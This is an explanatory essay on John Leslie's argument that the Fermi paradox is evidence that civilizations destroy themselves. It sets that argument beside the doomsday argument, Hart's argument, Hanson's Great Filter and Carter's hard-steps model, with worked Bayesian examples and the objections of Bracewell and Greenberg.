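# John Leslie on the Fermi paradox as evidence that civilizations destroy themselves

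## The silent sky and the doomsday argument before 1996

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the reasons for expecting many civilizations elsewhere in the galaxy and the absence of any sign of them. Astronomers have found no signals from extraterrestrial civilizations and no large-scale engineering by them. One of many possible explanations for this silence is that technological species tend to destroy themselves soon after they appear.

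In *The End of the World*, the Canadian philosopher John Leslie (1996) treated one explanation for the silent sky, that civilizations destroy themselves, as a possible warning about the human future. He set it beside the doomsday argument, which infers from how early in human history we live that human extinction is probably nearer than it seems. Others had proposed both ideas before him.

### Fermi's question

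In the summer of 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. During a conversation about something else he asked, more or less, "Where is everybody?" The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

Fermi died in 1954 and apparently published nothing on the subject. The story rests on letters that his three companions wrote to Eric Jones in 1984. In *Where Is Everybody?* (1985), Jones dated the conversation with the help of a *New Yorker* cartoon about flying saucers that Konopinski remembered from the walk to lunch. York, who wrote the fullest letter, recalled Fermi estimating the chances of earthlike planets, of life, of humans and of lasting high technology, and concluding that Earth should have had visitors long ago and many times over.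 He also recalled Fermi offering three explanations for their absence: interstellar flight is impossible, it is never worth the effort, or technological civilization does not last long enough to achieve it. If York remembered correctly, the early death of civilizations was among the proposed answers from the start, but he warned that his memory of Fermi's explanations was hazy and that Jones should probably discount them.

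In *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, Gray (2016) objects to the name. The phrase first appeared in print in 1977, and Gray argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of extraterrestrials. Gray is persuasive about the phrase but less convincing about Fermi, because the evidence for Fermi's doubts about travel comes mostly from the remarks that York told Jones to discount. York remembered more firmly a calculation showing that visitors were overdue, which is close to the modern paradox.

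### The lifetime of a civilization

Self-destruction entered the scientific discussion through an equation. In November 1961 a small group of scientists met at Green Bank, West Virginia, to discuss the search for extraterrestrial life. The astronomer Frank Drake, who had already run the first radio search, wrote the agenda on the blackboard as a product of seven factors:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

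N is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. R is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets on which life arises, becomes intelligent, and becomes able to communicate across interstellar distances. L is the number of years for which a civilization remains detectable. Drake (2010) recalls, in an account written with Dava Sobel, that the group's best estimates for the first six factors multiplied out to roughly 1, so N was about equal to L. If civilizations remain detectable for a century, the galaxy holds about a hundred of them at any time, and if they remain detectable for ten million years, it holds about ten million. The observatory's director, Otto Struve, closed the meeting with a toast to the value of L.

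Carl Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, described two extremes for L, the lifetime of a communicating civilization. A civilization might destroy itself within a hundred years of becoming able to communicate, or it might learn to live with itself and probably last more than a hundred million years. He thought it a "sober possibility" that L for Earth would be measured in decades. But he expected at least a few per cent of civilizations to survive, so he settled on an average of ten million years, which implied a million civilizations in the galaxy. If 95 civilizations in a hundred die within a century and the other five last 200 million years, the mean lifetime is still ten million years. Most civilizations could therefore destroy themselves without leaving the galaxy empty.

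The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii also thought the estimate depended chiefly on L, in a book he wrote with Sagan, *Intelligent Life In The Universe* (1966). Sagan had written his 1963 paper partly in reply to the "very pessimistic" figures for L given by the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. Von Hoerner's *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973) has a section titled "Where is Everybody?" and lists self-destruction among the crises that technology brings on. He reasoned that weapon systems become obsolete every seven years or so, and that each changeover carries some risk of instability. If the risk of war at each changeover is 10 per cent, war becomes more likely than peace after 46 years. He wrote that many civilizations may end at this stage, but he did not think this alone explained the silence. He guessed that the survivors of such crises become so cautious,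 and so interested in other things, that they attempt nothing large enough for us to see.

### Hart's argument

The silence has several possible explanations. Perhaps no other civilizations exist. If they do, they may not travel, may not have had time to arrive, may be hiding, or may die out before they get far. The American astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, argued that only the first explanation works. He began from what he labelled Fact A: there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. If there were other intelligent species in the galaxy, he argued, they would eventually have developed space travel and colonized it, and they would be here. He concluded from their absence that they do not exist.

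In most of the paper, Hart tried to eliminate the alternatives. To counter the claim that interstellar travel is too hard, he calculated that a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Sirius in 88 years, and that with nuclear fusion it would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and stop again. The crew could sleep through the voyage, live longer than we do, or leave the arrival to their descendants.

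He then estimated how long colonization would take. If a species settled the hundred nearest stars and each colony sent out its own ships without pausing, the frontier would advance at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pausing between voyages for about as long as a voyage lasts would roughly double the time. Any species that set out more than two million years ago should therefore have arrived. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, 5,000 times as long, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first two spacefaring species had appeared within two million years of each other.

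Hart grouped the remaining answers as "sociological" explanations. Extraterrestrials might prefer contemplation to exploring, keep Earth as a wildlife preserve, or destroy themselves in nuclear war soon after discovering atomic energy. He named the last of these the Self-destruction Hypothesis. He objected that each explanation would have to hold for every species in the galaxy at all times. He thought one or two civilizations might have blown themselves up, but found it implausible that all of 10,000 had. He added that nobody had proposed a way to test such a hypothesis, and that humans, the only technological species available for study, had not destroyed themselves.

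Self-destruction meets this objection better than similar explanations do. It easily explains why a species stays silent at every later time, because extinction is permanent, whereas a contemplative species may take up space travel a thousand years later. It is much harder to show that self-destruction would silence every species. The catastrophe has to happen almost without exception, and before a species has settled other stars, since a war on the home planet would leave distant colonies alive. Von Hoerner saw the same difficulty in an interview with Gearhart, in *von Hoerner on SETI*. He suggested that civilizations might either blow themselves up or stagnate, then admitted that he could not see why there should not be "an exception or two in a billion of cases".

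The more civilizations arise, the more uniformly they must fail for the hypothesis to hold. Hart's figure of 10,000 comes from optimists about life in the galaxy. If only three or four technological species had ever appeared, they could all have failed without any law of history requiring it.

Hart's reasoning has gaps. Gray points out that it assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that the colonies would then last for millions or billions of years. The physicist Frank Tipler tried to close some of the gaps in 1980 by replacing the colonists with self-replicating machines, which he thought could explore or colonize the galaxy in under 300 million years. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler's argument when he cut off NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1981.

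### Bayes' rule and the doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses a person's place in the order of human births as evidence, rather than astronomy. It applies Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence. For each rival hypothesis, one starts with the prior, its probability before taking the evidence into account, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true. One then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives each hypothesis its revised probability, or posterior.

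Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, explains the rule with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered in order from 1. A fair coin decides which urn to use, and a ball drawn at random from it turns out to be number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. Because the priors are equal, the odds after the draw are 100,000 to 1 in favour of the small urn, a posterior probability of 99.999 per cent. If the prior probability of using the small urn had been only one in a million, drawing ball number 7 would have raised it to 9 per cent.

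The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people. About 60 billion humans have been born so far, so a person alive around the year 2000 has a birth rank of roughly 60 billion. Suppose, for simplicity, that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that other evidence gives the smaller total a prior probability of 5 per cent.

| Total humans ever | Prior | Chance of a given birth rank | Prior × chance | Posterior |
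|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 5% | 1 in 200 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 98% |
| 200 trillion | 95% | 1 in 200 trillion | 4.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 2% |

The smaller total makes any particular rank 1,000 times more likely, which outweighs the prior odds of 19 to 1 against the smaller total. The exact rank does not affect the result, provided that rank would exist under both hypotheses. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, considers the same two totals and notes that the short future is nearly certain unless its prior probability was about one in a thousand or less. At one in a thousand, the posterior probability is one half.

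The result concerns the total number of births rather than the number of years left. A total of 200 billion leaves 140 billion still to come, and a steady population of 12 billion with lifespans of 80 years would take more than nine centuries to produce them. A smaller or longer-lived population would take longer. In reality there are many possible totals rather than two, which changes the figures, but the shift always favours smaller totals.

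Most of the doomsday argument is arithmetic. The contested step is treating oneself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. The general rule, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, is that one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers in some class. But we were not actually selected at random, and we know things about ourselves that go with being born late in human history. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, observe that a person who reads English could hardly have been the first human. They accept Leslie's answer that one should reason only from characteristics unconnected with birth order, but raise a different objection, that a longer human history also offers more chances of being born into it.

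### Carter, Leslie and Gott

The physicist Brandon Carter, also known for an argument about improbable steps in evolution, was the first to think of the doomsday argument. He presented it in lectures in the early 1980s but left it largely unpublished. Leslie heard of it through Tipler and in 1989 gave the first clear statement in print. In a 1990 paper that Bostrom quotes, Leslie reasoned that if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, he might be among the first 0.00001 per cent of all humans who will ever live. If humanity is about to die out, he argued, he is a fairly ordinary human, because the population has grown so fast that "anything up to about 30 per cent" of all humans born so far were alive at the time. That upper bound looks high, as Kopf and colleagues put the share at 5 to 10 per cent, but even that is enough to make a person alive now fairly typical of a species near its end.

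The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion independently and published his version, which is based on durations, in *Nature* in 1993. If someone observes a thing at no special moment in its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that the moment falls outside the first and last 2.5 per cent of that existence. In that case, the thing's future will last between one thirty-ninth and 39 times as long as its past. Gott took the human species to be 200,000 years old, which gave it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He also put the chance that humans will colonize the galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonization would produce at least a billion times as many people as have lived so far.

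Gott's formula has no place for a prior, which Bostrom regards as a fatal flaw, since someone who knows of a plot to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to predict how long it will last. Gott later replied that he had been assuming a deliberately vague prior, but we know too much about wars, diseases and asteroids for a vague prior to be the right one. Leslie first estimates the risk from such dangers and then uses the doomsday argument to adjust that estimate, so the argument alone does not give him a probability of extinction.

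Leslie came to the subject from cosmology and the anthropic principle, the idea that what we observe must be compatible with our being there to observe it. His earlier book *Universes* (1989) contains a well-known parable about a man who survives a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen and must ask whether luck is enough to explain it. In the seven chapters of *The End of the World*, Leslie first surveys threats, starting with war, pollution and disease, and then judges how large the risks are. A chapter on ethics discusses why human history is worth prolonging at all. Two chapters set out the doomsday argument and test it against objections, and the last chapter covers the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge. Leslie did not think doom was certain, and he hoped that people who came to think the risks larger than they had supposed would work harder to reduce them.

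## Leslie's argument from silence and its fit with the doomsday argument

### The first of a million species

Six years after the book, Leslie (2002), in *'Doom soon' scenarios*, a newspaper article about human extinction, stated the argument from silence in a single paragraph. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Intelligent life evolves easily, so our part of the universe will eventually produce a great many technological species, perhaps a million.
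2. If such species usually lasted, we would see signs of those that arose before us.
3. We see no such signs.
4. So either humans are the first of the million, or earlier species arose and have since disappeared.
5. It would be "altogether too extraordinary" for humans to be the first.

Leslie concluded that it is more sensible to believe that many intelligent races evolved before us and destroyed themselves soon after developing advanced technology. He assumed step 1 and left step 2 unstated. His conclusion also goes slightly beyond the steps, since a species can disappear without destroying itself.

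The improbability in step 5 comes from the number of species. If a million species evolve independently, on different planets and at different times, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being first.

Leslie had been more cautious in *Anthropic Prediction*, a paper he wrote before the book. There he took our failure to detect extraterrestrial intelligence to suggest that either the universe will have had only a few technological civilizations by the time it ends, or such civilizations typically destroy themselves too quickly to be easily detectable. In 2002 he set aside the first possibility by assuming that intelligence evolves easily.

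### Rarity or self-destruction

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that intelligence is rare, a 40 per cent chance that it is common and lasting, and a 20 per cent chance that it is common but destroys itself. One would expect a silent sky if intelligence is rare or destroys itself. If it is common and lasting, only the first of the million species would find the sky silent.

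| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the silence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is rare | 40% | 1 | about 67% |
| Common and lasting | 40% | 1 in a million | about 0% |
| Common and self-destroying | 20% | 1 | about 33% |

The silence almost rules out common, lasting species, but it leaves rarity twice as probable as self-destruction, just as it was before the observation. For someone already sure that intelligence is common, only the last two rows matter, and the probability of self-destruction rises from one third to near certainty. Leslie gave this argument in 2002.

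The result therefore depends mostly on the priors. If rarity starts at 90 per cent and the other two hypotheses at 5 per cent each, the silence raises the probability of self-destruction only from 5 to 5.3 per cent. If rarity starts at 10 per cent and the others at 45 per cent each, the silence raises it from 45 to 82 per cent.

Our own existence does not count against the view that intelligent life is rare, as Leslie explained in *Anthropic Prediction*. If the evolution of intelligence always requires improbable events, then all observers live where those events happened. Humans would find themselves on such a planet even if it were the only one in the galaxy. In the same paper, Leslie reported with apparent respect Brandon Carter's prediction that intelligence like ours is unique in our galaxy. He therefore knew the case for rarity well when he assumed the opposite for a newspaper audience.

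The example also favours self-destruction by giving the silence a probability of 1 on that hypothesis. Suppose a million species came before us and each had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving and becoming visible. The probability that none did is then about 37 per cent. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance, the probability falls to about one in 22,000. These figures quantify Hart's objection that self-destruction would have to hold for every species.

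Leslie's view of the human future makes this requirement more worrying. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* quotes a passage from the book in which Leslie calls the next century and a half "a period of grave danger" and says that if humanity got through it, we would have an excellent chance of lasting many more millennia. If other species face a similar period and the survivors also tend to last, the silence means that hardly any got through.

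### Two arguments about being early

In the 2002 article, Leslie turned next to the doomsday argument, which he said "looks almost exactly like" the argument from silence. If all humans believed themselves to be among the first millionth ever born, he remarked, only one in a million would be right. In both arguments, he refused to accept that we are exceptionally early, among species or among humans, when a less surprising explanation is available.

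Both explanations make us ordinary. In the argument from silence, Leslie supposes that other species came before us and died out, while in the doomsday argument he supposes that fewer people will come after us than we would otherwise expect. The doomsday argument is therefore directly about the human future, but it provides no evidence about other species or what might kill us. The argument from silence is about the past of other species, and it applies to our future only if we resemble them.

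If intelligent life is rare, the argument from silence fails because there are no dead civilizations to learn from. The doomsday argument is unaffected because it counts only humans. Similarly, discovering an ancient civilization elsewhere would show that a technological species can last, which is a reason to lower one's initial estimate of the danger. But it would not change anyone's place in the order of human births, which the doomsday argument relies on.

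Leslie also uses imaginary extraterrestrials to defend the doomsday argument. In *The end is nigh*, an article published shortly before the book, Leslie (1996) asks readers to suppose that 100,000 technological civilizations of roughly equal size will evolve during the lifetime of the universe. One of them has to be the earliest, but people should not hurry to believe that they live in it, because only about one in 100,000 of those who believed this would be right. This figure depends on the civilizations being about the same size, so that each contains an equal share of all individuals. The book has a similar passage about "many thousand intelligent races", which the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell quotes in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996).

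Leslie uses this thought experiment to get readers to agree that they should not assume they belong to the earliest civilization, and then to reason in the same way about their place among humans. He does not claim that the civilizations exist, and his point would be the same if we had detected many signals instead of silence. The comparison makes the doomsday argument easier to accept, but it does not prove that individual humans may treat their birth ranks as random.

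Leslie came closer to combining the two arguments when he answered an objection in *Anthropic Prediction*. In the objection, the universe contains two human races, one ending in 2100 and the other lasting immensely longer. If equal numbers of people live before 2100 in each, someone alive today is as likely to belong to one as to the other, so living before 2100 seems to be no evidence that our race will end soon. Leslie replied that in such a universe a human could expect to live after 2100 in the long-lasting race. We do not, so the universe is probably not like that. If the same reasoning holds for alien species, it counts against the existence of any populous, long-lived civilization. The silence also counts against such civilizations, but this argument uses no astronomical evidence.

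### Leslie's estimates of the risk

Leslie did not use the silence to set his starting figures. In the February 1996 article he first put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, which he called a "guesstimate", then raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument. He was a little more hopeful in the book, due out the following month. Bracewell quotes him as inclined to put the chance of avoiding extinction over the same period "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies a risk of about 30 per cent. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports Leslie's explanation that he had started from 5 per cent for this estimate too.

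In 2002 Leslie considered a longer period. Looking only at the dangers, he gave humans about an 80 per cent chance of surviving for millions of years, but after considering our place in the order of human births, he thought that Doom Soon "quite probably" awaits us. By "soon" he meant before galactic colonization has properly begun, which could well be within the next few centuries.

Bracewell thought these estimates too casual for a book that discussed risk in such technical detail. Leslie had declined to combine the separate dangers mathematically, on the grounds that the total cannot exceed 100 per cent. Bracewell pointed out that one can calculate a combined risk of death for each year, and from that an expected survival time. He was right about the method, but it needs a probability for each danger, and nobody had a reliable one for most of them.

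Leslie's increases are much smaller than the bare calculation would give. In the earlier example with 200 billion or 200 trillion humans, a prior of 5 per cent became a posterior of about 98 per cent. In *Anthropic Prediction*, Leslie supposed that a human has a 10 per cent chance of living in the 1990s if the race ends by 2100, and a 0.1 per cent chance if it lasts for many more centuries. Those figures raise a 1 per cent risk to just over 50 per cent, and would raise a 5 per cent risk to 84 per cent. For the risk to rise from 5 per cent to only 30 or 40 per cent, birth rank must favour Doom Soon by a factor of about 8 to 13, instead of the 1,000 and 100 in these two examples.

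Leslie told Smith that he stopped at 30 per cent because the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent. When someone draws a ball from an urn, the urn already holds a definite number of balls. But if the future depends on chance events that have not yet happened, there may be no definite number of future humans for a birth rank to be evidence about.

Leslie did not think this destroyed the doomsday argument. He noted in *Anthropic Prediction* that some physicists still believe the world is deterministic, and that chance at the level of physics may have little influence on whether humans survive a pollution crisis. He added that anyone who calls long survival highly probable must already think chance events are unlikely to prevent it. The doomsday argument therefore still counts against that confidence. Chance does not weaken the argument from silence in the same way, because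 the extinctions it infers have already happened.

His later writings still allowed for chance. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, referred to a weakened form of the doomsday argument for an indeterministic world, and thought humans might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, granted that in such a world the reasoning may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion. But Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, still held that humanity's chances of colonizing the galaxy "cannot be high", and that we should work to make them as high as possible.

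### The causes he feared

In 2002 Leslie considered biological warfare the likeliest cause of early human extinction. He feared that germs would become a poor country's substitute for the atomic bomb. An attacker's own vaccines might fail, or a nation losing a war might accept the risk of killing everyone. He also feared accidents, and mentioned that Australian researchers had mistakenly created a genetically modified mousepox that killed every infected mouse.

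His 1996 article covers a wider range of dangers, including nuclear war, loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming and new diseases. Leslie thought computers were a nearer threat than self-replicating nanotechnology, which he expected to take two or three centuries. Computers helped control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. He reported that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and that several thought it might be good if computers then replaced us entirely. Leslie objected that computers, however clever, might never be conscious, in which case they would not have lives worth living. Computers are one of more than twenty entries in the book's list of dangers, which Bracewell reproduces.

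Not all of these dangers would explain the silence. Damage to an ozone layer depends on the planet and its inhabitants. Computers that replaced their makers might travel through the galaxy themselves. Biological warfare is a better explanation, but it too would have to destroy civilizations almost everywhere.

The candidate that best fits the silence is also the most speculative. Physicists have considered whether space is filled with a field that is only "metastable", like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. A sufficiently violent experiment might knock the field out of that state. A bubble of altered space would then expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including distant colonies. In *Anthropic Prediction*, Leslie suggested that technological civilizations almost everywhere might perform such an experiment soon after they develop. Nobody would see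 the result, because the bubble would arrive almost as soon as the light from the disaster.

Leslie admitted that the danger might be illusory. Cosmic rays have long collided at energies far above those of human experiments, by a factor that he put in 2002 at perhaps several million. But he worried that our region's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since we could not be here to observe it if the collisions had destroyed it. Carter wrote to Leslie that he was not significantly more alarmed by this danger, given all the more obvious ones.

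### Objections from Bracewell and Greenberg

Bracewell mainly objected that no observation could ever invalidate the anthropic theory Leslie relied on. He compared it to the theory that there are universes beyond the observable one, and said that scientists do not value ideas for which nobody can suggest a test. He also objected that we do not yet know whether our position in the universe is unusual, which is why people search for other intelligent life.

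Leslie had already answered a similar complaint from the physicist Heinz Pagels in *Anthropic Prediction*. He agreed that the anthropic principle is a tautology and so cannot fail a test, but argued that, together with facts about the world, it encourages predictions that can fail. One of his examples was a prediction about what future searches for extraterrestrials will find. If searchers discovered many old civilizations, both of his explanations for the silence would be wrong. The doomsday argument is harder to test, since only very long human survival would count against it.

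The philosopher Mark Greenberg, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books in 1999, attacked the comparison between people and numbered balls. Suppose an urn holds either ten balls or a hundred, and someone draws number 3. This is evidence for ten balls only if every ball in the urn had an equal chance of being drawn and number 3 was certain to be in the urn even if it held only ten. If the ten could be any ten of the numbers from 1 to 100, drawing number 3 is no evidence either way.

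Greenberg argued that human births cannot meet both conditions. If you could have had any birth rank in a history of thousands of billions of people, you might never have existed in a shorter one. If you would have existed in both, as one of the first hundred billion, then your early birth is equally likely in both and is no evidence for either. He also rejected Leslie's habit of asking how many people would be right if everyone made the same bet, because a proportion in a population need not be the probability for any member of it. For example, Florida may have a higher annual death rate than Georgia even if people of every age are safer in Florida, because a larger share of Floridians are old.

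According to Greenberg, Leslie found it counter-intuitive that a person's chance of being born increases with the number of humans. Leslie considered only one probability relevant, the probability of finding oneself in the twentieth century given that one had been born human. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie insisted that only the actual course of history matters, and that a vast future population would make us exceptionally early even if we could not have been born later. Greenberg replied that this begs the question, because unless we had some chance of being born later, Leslie was merely asserting that most humans are unlikely to live in the future.

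Greenberg also complained that the doomsday argument would lead to the same warning at any time in history. A Roman could have used it and been wrong. In *The Long View*, another review of the book, Reilly (1998) reports Leslie's answer that the Roman would have been in an unlikely, early position, and that the population explosion of the last two centuries has changed the odds. This answer is reasonable, because any rule based on probability is wrong for some of the people who use it, but it does not show that Leslie's rule is the right one.

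Greenberg is right that nothing in the process of human birth makes a person's rank random. In a paper listed in his *Preprint archive*, Bostrom answers a similar critic, maintaining that the doomsday argument presupposes random sampling only as a metaphor. If so, the disagreement is about how to assign degrees of belief, and Bostrom himself finds the argument inconclusive. Leslie found it counter-intuitive that one's own existence is likelier if there are more people. This idea is close to what philosophers now call the self-indication assumption, which many of them use to cancel the doomsday argument.

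Greenberg's objection applies less strongly to the argument from silence. Leslie compares lasting species with self-destroying ones but assumes a million species in either case, so humans need not be less likely to exist on one hypothesis than on the other. Species on separate planets also evolve independently, which is a physical reason to treat their order as partly random. That reason doesn't apply to the order of human births, because each generation produces the next. But if earlier species had lasted, one of them might have settled Earth before humans could evolve, and we would not be here to notice whether the sky was silent.

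## The Great Filter of Hanson and Bostrom

Leslie assumed that intelligence evolves easily when he argued from the silence in 2002. The American economist Robin Hanson (1998) treated this as the open question in *The Great Filter*, an essay he wrote in 1996 and later revised. He argued that something makes dead matter extremely unlikely to give rise to a civilization that spreads through space, and he asked how much of that obstacle humanity has already passed.

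### Nine stages and one observation

Hanson starts from the observation that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could, and that a few members of one species are enough to begin filling a new one. If our descendants remain free to compete and disagree, some of them will probably try to settle other stars, even if most prefer to stay at home. He thought there was a better than one in a thousand chance that, within a million years, they would be expanding at close to the speed of light. Once the expansion was too large for any single disaster to end, only another expanding civilization could stop it.

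Such colonists would be easy to detect. They might turn a star's asteroids into solar collectors, which would change the star's light, or take whole stars apart. But astronomers can explain the planets, stars and galaxies they see without supposing that life has altered them, and these explanations work very well. Hanson concluded that no civilization had begun such an expansion anywhere in the universe from which its effects could have reached us. This goes further than Hart's Fact A, which was only about visitors to Earth.

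Hanson listed nine stages on the way to such an expansion:

1. A suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A colonization explosion

There are about a billion trillion stars in the visible universe, and as far as we can tell nothing around any of them has reached the ninth stage. At least one stage must therefore be much harder to reach than it looks. Hanson calls this total improbability the Great Filter, whether it lies in one step or many.

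Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step happened, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how humans could colonize the galaxy. Hanson argued that these accounts cannot all be right. The easier it was for life to reach our stage, the less likely we are to get much further. He therefore thought that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, although valuable.

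### Hanson's references to Leslie

Leslie commented on the essay, and Hanson thanks him along with Brandon Carter and Nick Bostrom. Hanson also refers readers to *The End of the World* for a long list of disasters that could prevent humans from expanding. If much of the filter lies ahead, he writes, at least one such disaster must be much more probable than it looks.

Hanson also wrote that his concern "has a different basis" from the statistical doomsday arguments of Gott and Leslie, which depend much more on auxiliary assumptions. He did not discuss Leslie's argument from silence, and he cited Hart and Tipler for the observation itself.

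Hanson's claim to need fewer assumptions is reasonable for the size of the filter. If some civilizations would expand visibly whenever they could, we can estimate from the number of stars roughly how improbable the whole path to such expansion must be. But the danger to humans depends on where the filter lies, and Hanson relies on uncertain biology to locate it. In Hanson's terms, Leslie's 2002 argument assumes there is no early filter, which leaves only a late one.

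### Why self-destruction is not enough

Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage avoids a fate such as nuclear war or ecological disaster. He pointed out that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained. If each of the billion trillion (10²¹) stars produced a civilization like ours, and one in a million of those survived and expanded, there would be 10¹⁵ expanding civilizations, but we see none.

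Leslie's argument requires a less deadly catastrophe because he started with only a million intelligent species. But if 10²¹ stars produced only those million, intelligence would have evolved around only one star in 10¹⁵. By Hanson's standard that is already an enormous early filter, even though Leslie described intelligence as evolving easily.

Hanson was also sceptical of theories that every civilization either destroys itself or gives up expansion. Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that civilizations must lose their aggression and territoriality to survive, and would then have little interest in galactic empires. Hanson objected, as Hart had to similar theories, that this would have to be true of almost every civilization, and that Sagan and Newman had given no reason to expect that. He thought physical scientists looked for the answer in social science because it was the field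 they understood least. His own view is open to a similar complaint, since he placed most of the filter in the biological steps, which he thought we understand least. He did, however, warn readers against attributing miracles to whatever they do not understand.

Hanson's own illustration shows that the risk ahead could be far higher than any of Leslie's estimates even if nearly all of the filter is behind us. He counted about nine difficult biological steps, then added finding the right kind of planet and humanity's avoiding self-destruction. If each of these eleven steps has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of passing them all is one in 10²², which is small enough to explain the silence. Humanity would then have only a 1 per cent chance of avoiding destruction or a permanent ban on colonization. Hanson stressed that the filter need not be divided evenly, so this is not a forecast.

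### Carter's hard steps

Hanson's case for an early filter draws on an argument that Carter published in 1983, which Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared when Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Carter saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star lasts. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than that, we should expect to be on a younger Earth. If it normally took about as long as the Sun lasts, the match would be a coincidence.

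Carter therefore concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves, so observers can exist only on the rare ones where evolution was unusually quick. Even there, they are likely to appear only after much of the available time has passed.

How late they appear depends on the number of hard steps, meaning steps whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. On average, success comes halfway through the available time with one hard step, two thirds of the way through with two, and 80 per cent of the way through with four.

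Carter first proposed one or two hard steps, because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years. Later models predict that the biosphere will last only about 1.0 to 1.9 billion more years. Humans would then have appeared after 70 to 80 per cent of the available time, which suggests more steps. Carter reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), where he defined a hard step as one "against the odds within the allowed time".

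Hanson used locks to illustrate another point about hard steps. In his example, someone has one hour to open five combination locks in order by trial and error. The first lock has one dial and each later lock has one more, so each is ten times harder than the one before.

| Lock | Usual expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
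| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |

Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In those that do, the four-dial and five-dial locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. Neither lock would normally open within an hour, so each is about equally likely to open at any moment during that hour. Given that both did open, we can infer almost nothing about how difficult each lock was from the time it took.

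Likewise, we cannot tell from a billion-year gap in the fossil record whether the next evolutionary step would normally take 20 billion years or 20 trillion, so we cannot tell whether the early filter is large enough to explain the silence. The fossil record only lets us check whether the major innovations are spaced roughly as the model predicts.

Hanson thought the spacing fitted seven to nine hard steps at intervals of about 0.3 billion years. By the same reasoning, he expected Earth to remain habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years. Later estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years suggest fewer steps. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for these steps as the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart, which fits the later estimates better.

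### Arriving late without hard steps

Mills and colleagues do not accept that the fit shows these steps were improbable. Carter had found it hard to see why humans would have been "greatly delayed" if intelligence evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have appeared late because Earth became suitable for them late. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with more than half of today's oxygen. Oxygen did not settle at such levels until about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals need less, but for roughly the first half of that history there was probably too little even for them.

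The other main evidence for hard steps is that each candidate seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues point out that a step can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without a trace, or the first to succeed may have prevented others from following. Life, for example, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, destroying the conditions in which it began.

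They give the origin of chloroplasts as an example of how an event thought to be unique can turn out not to be. Biologists long believed that a complex cell had only once turned a captured photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of itself. Then biologists recognized that the ancestors of an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have discovered this second case.

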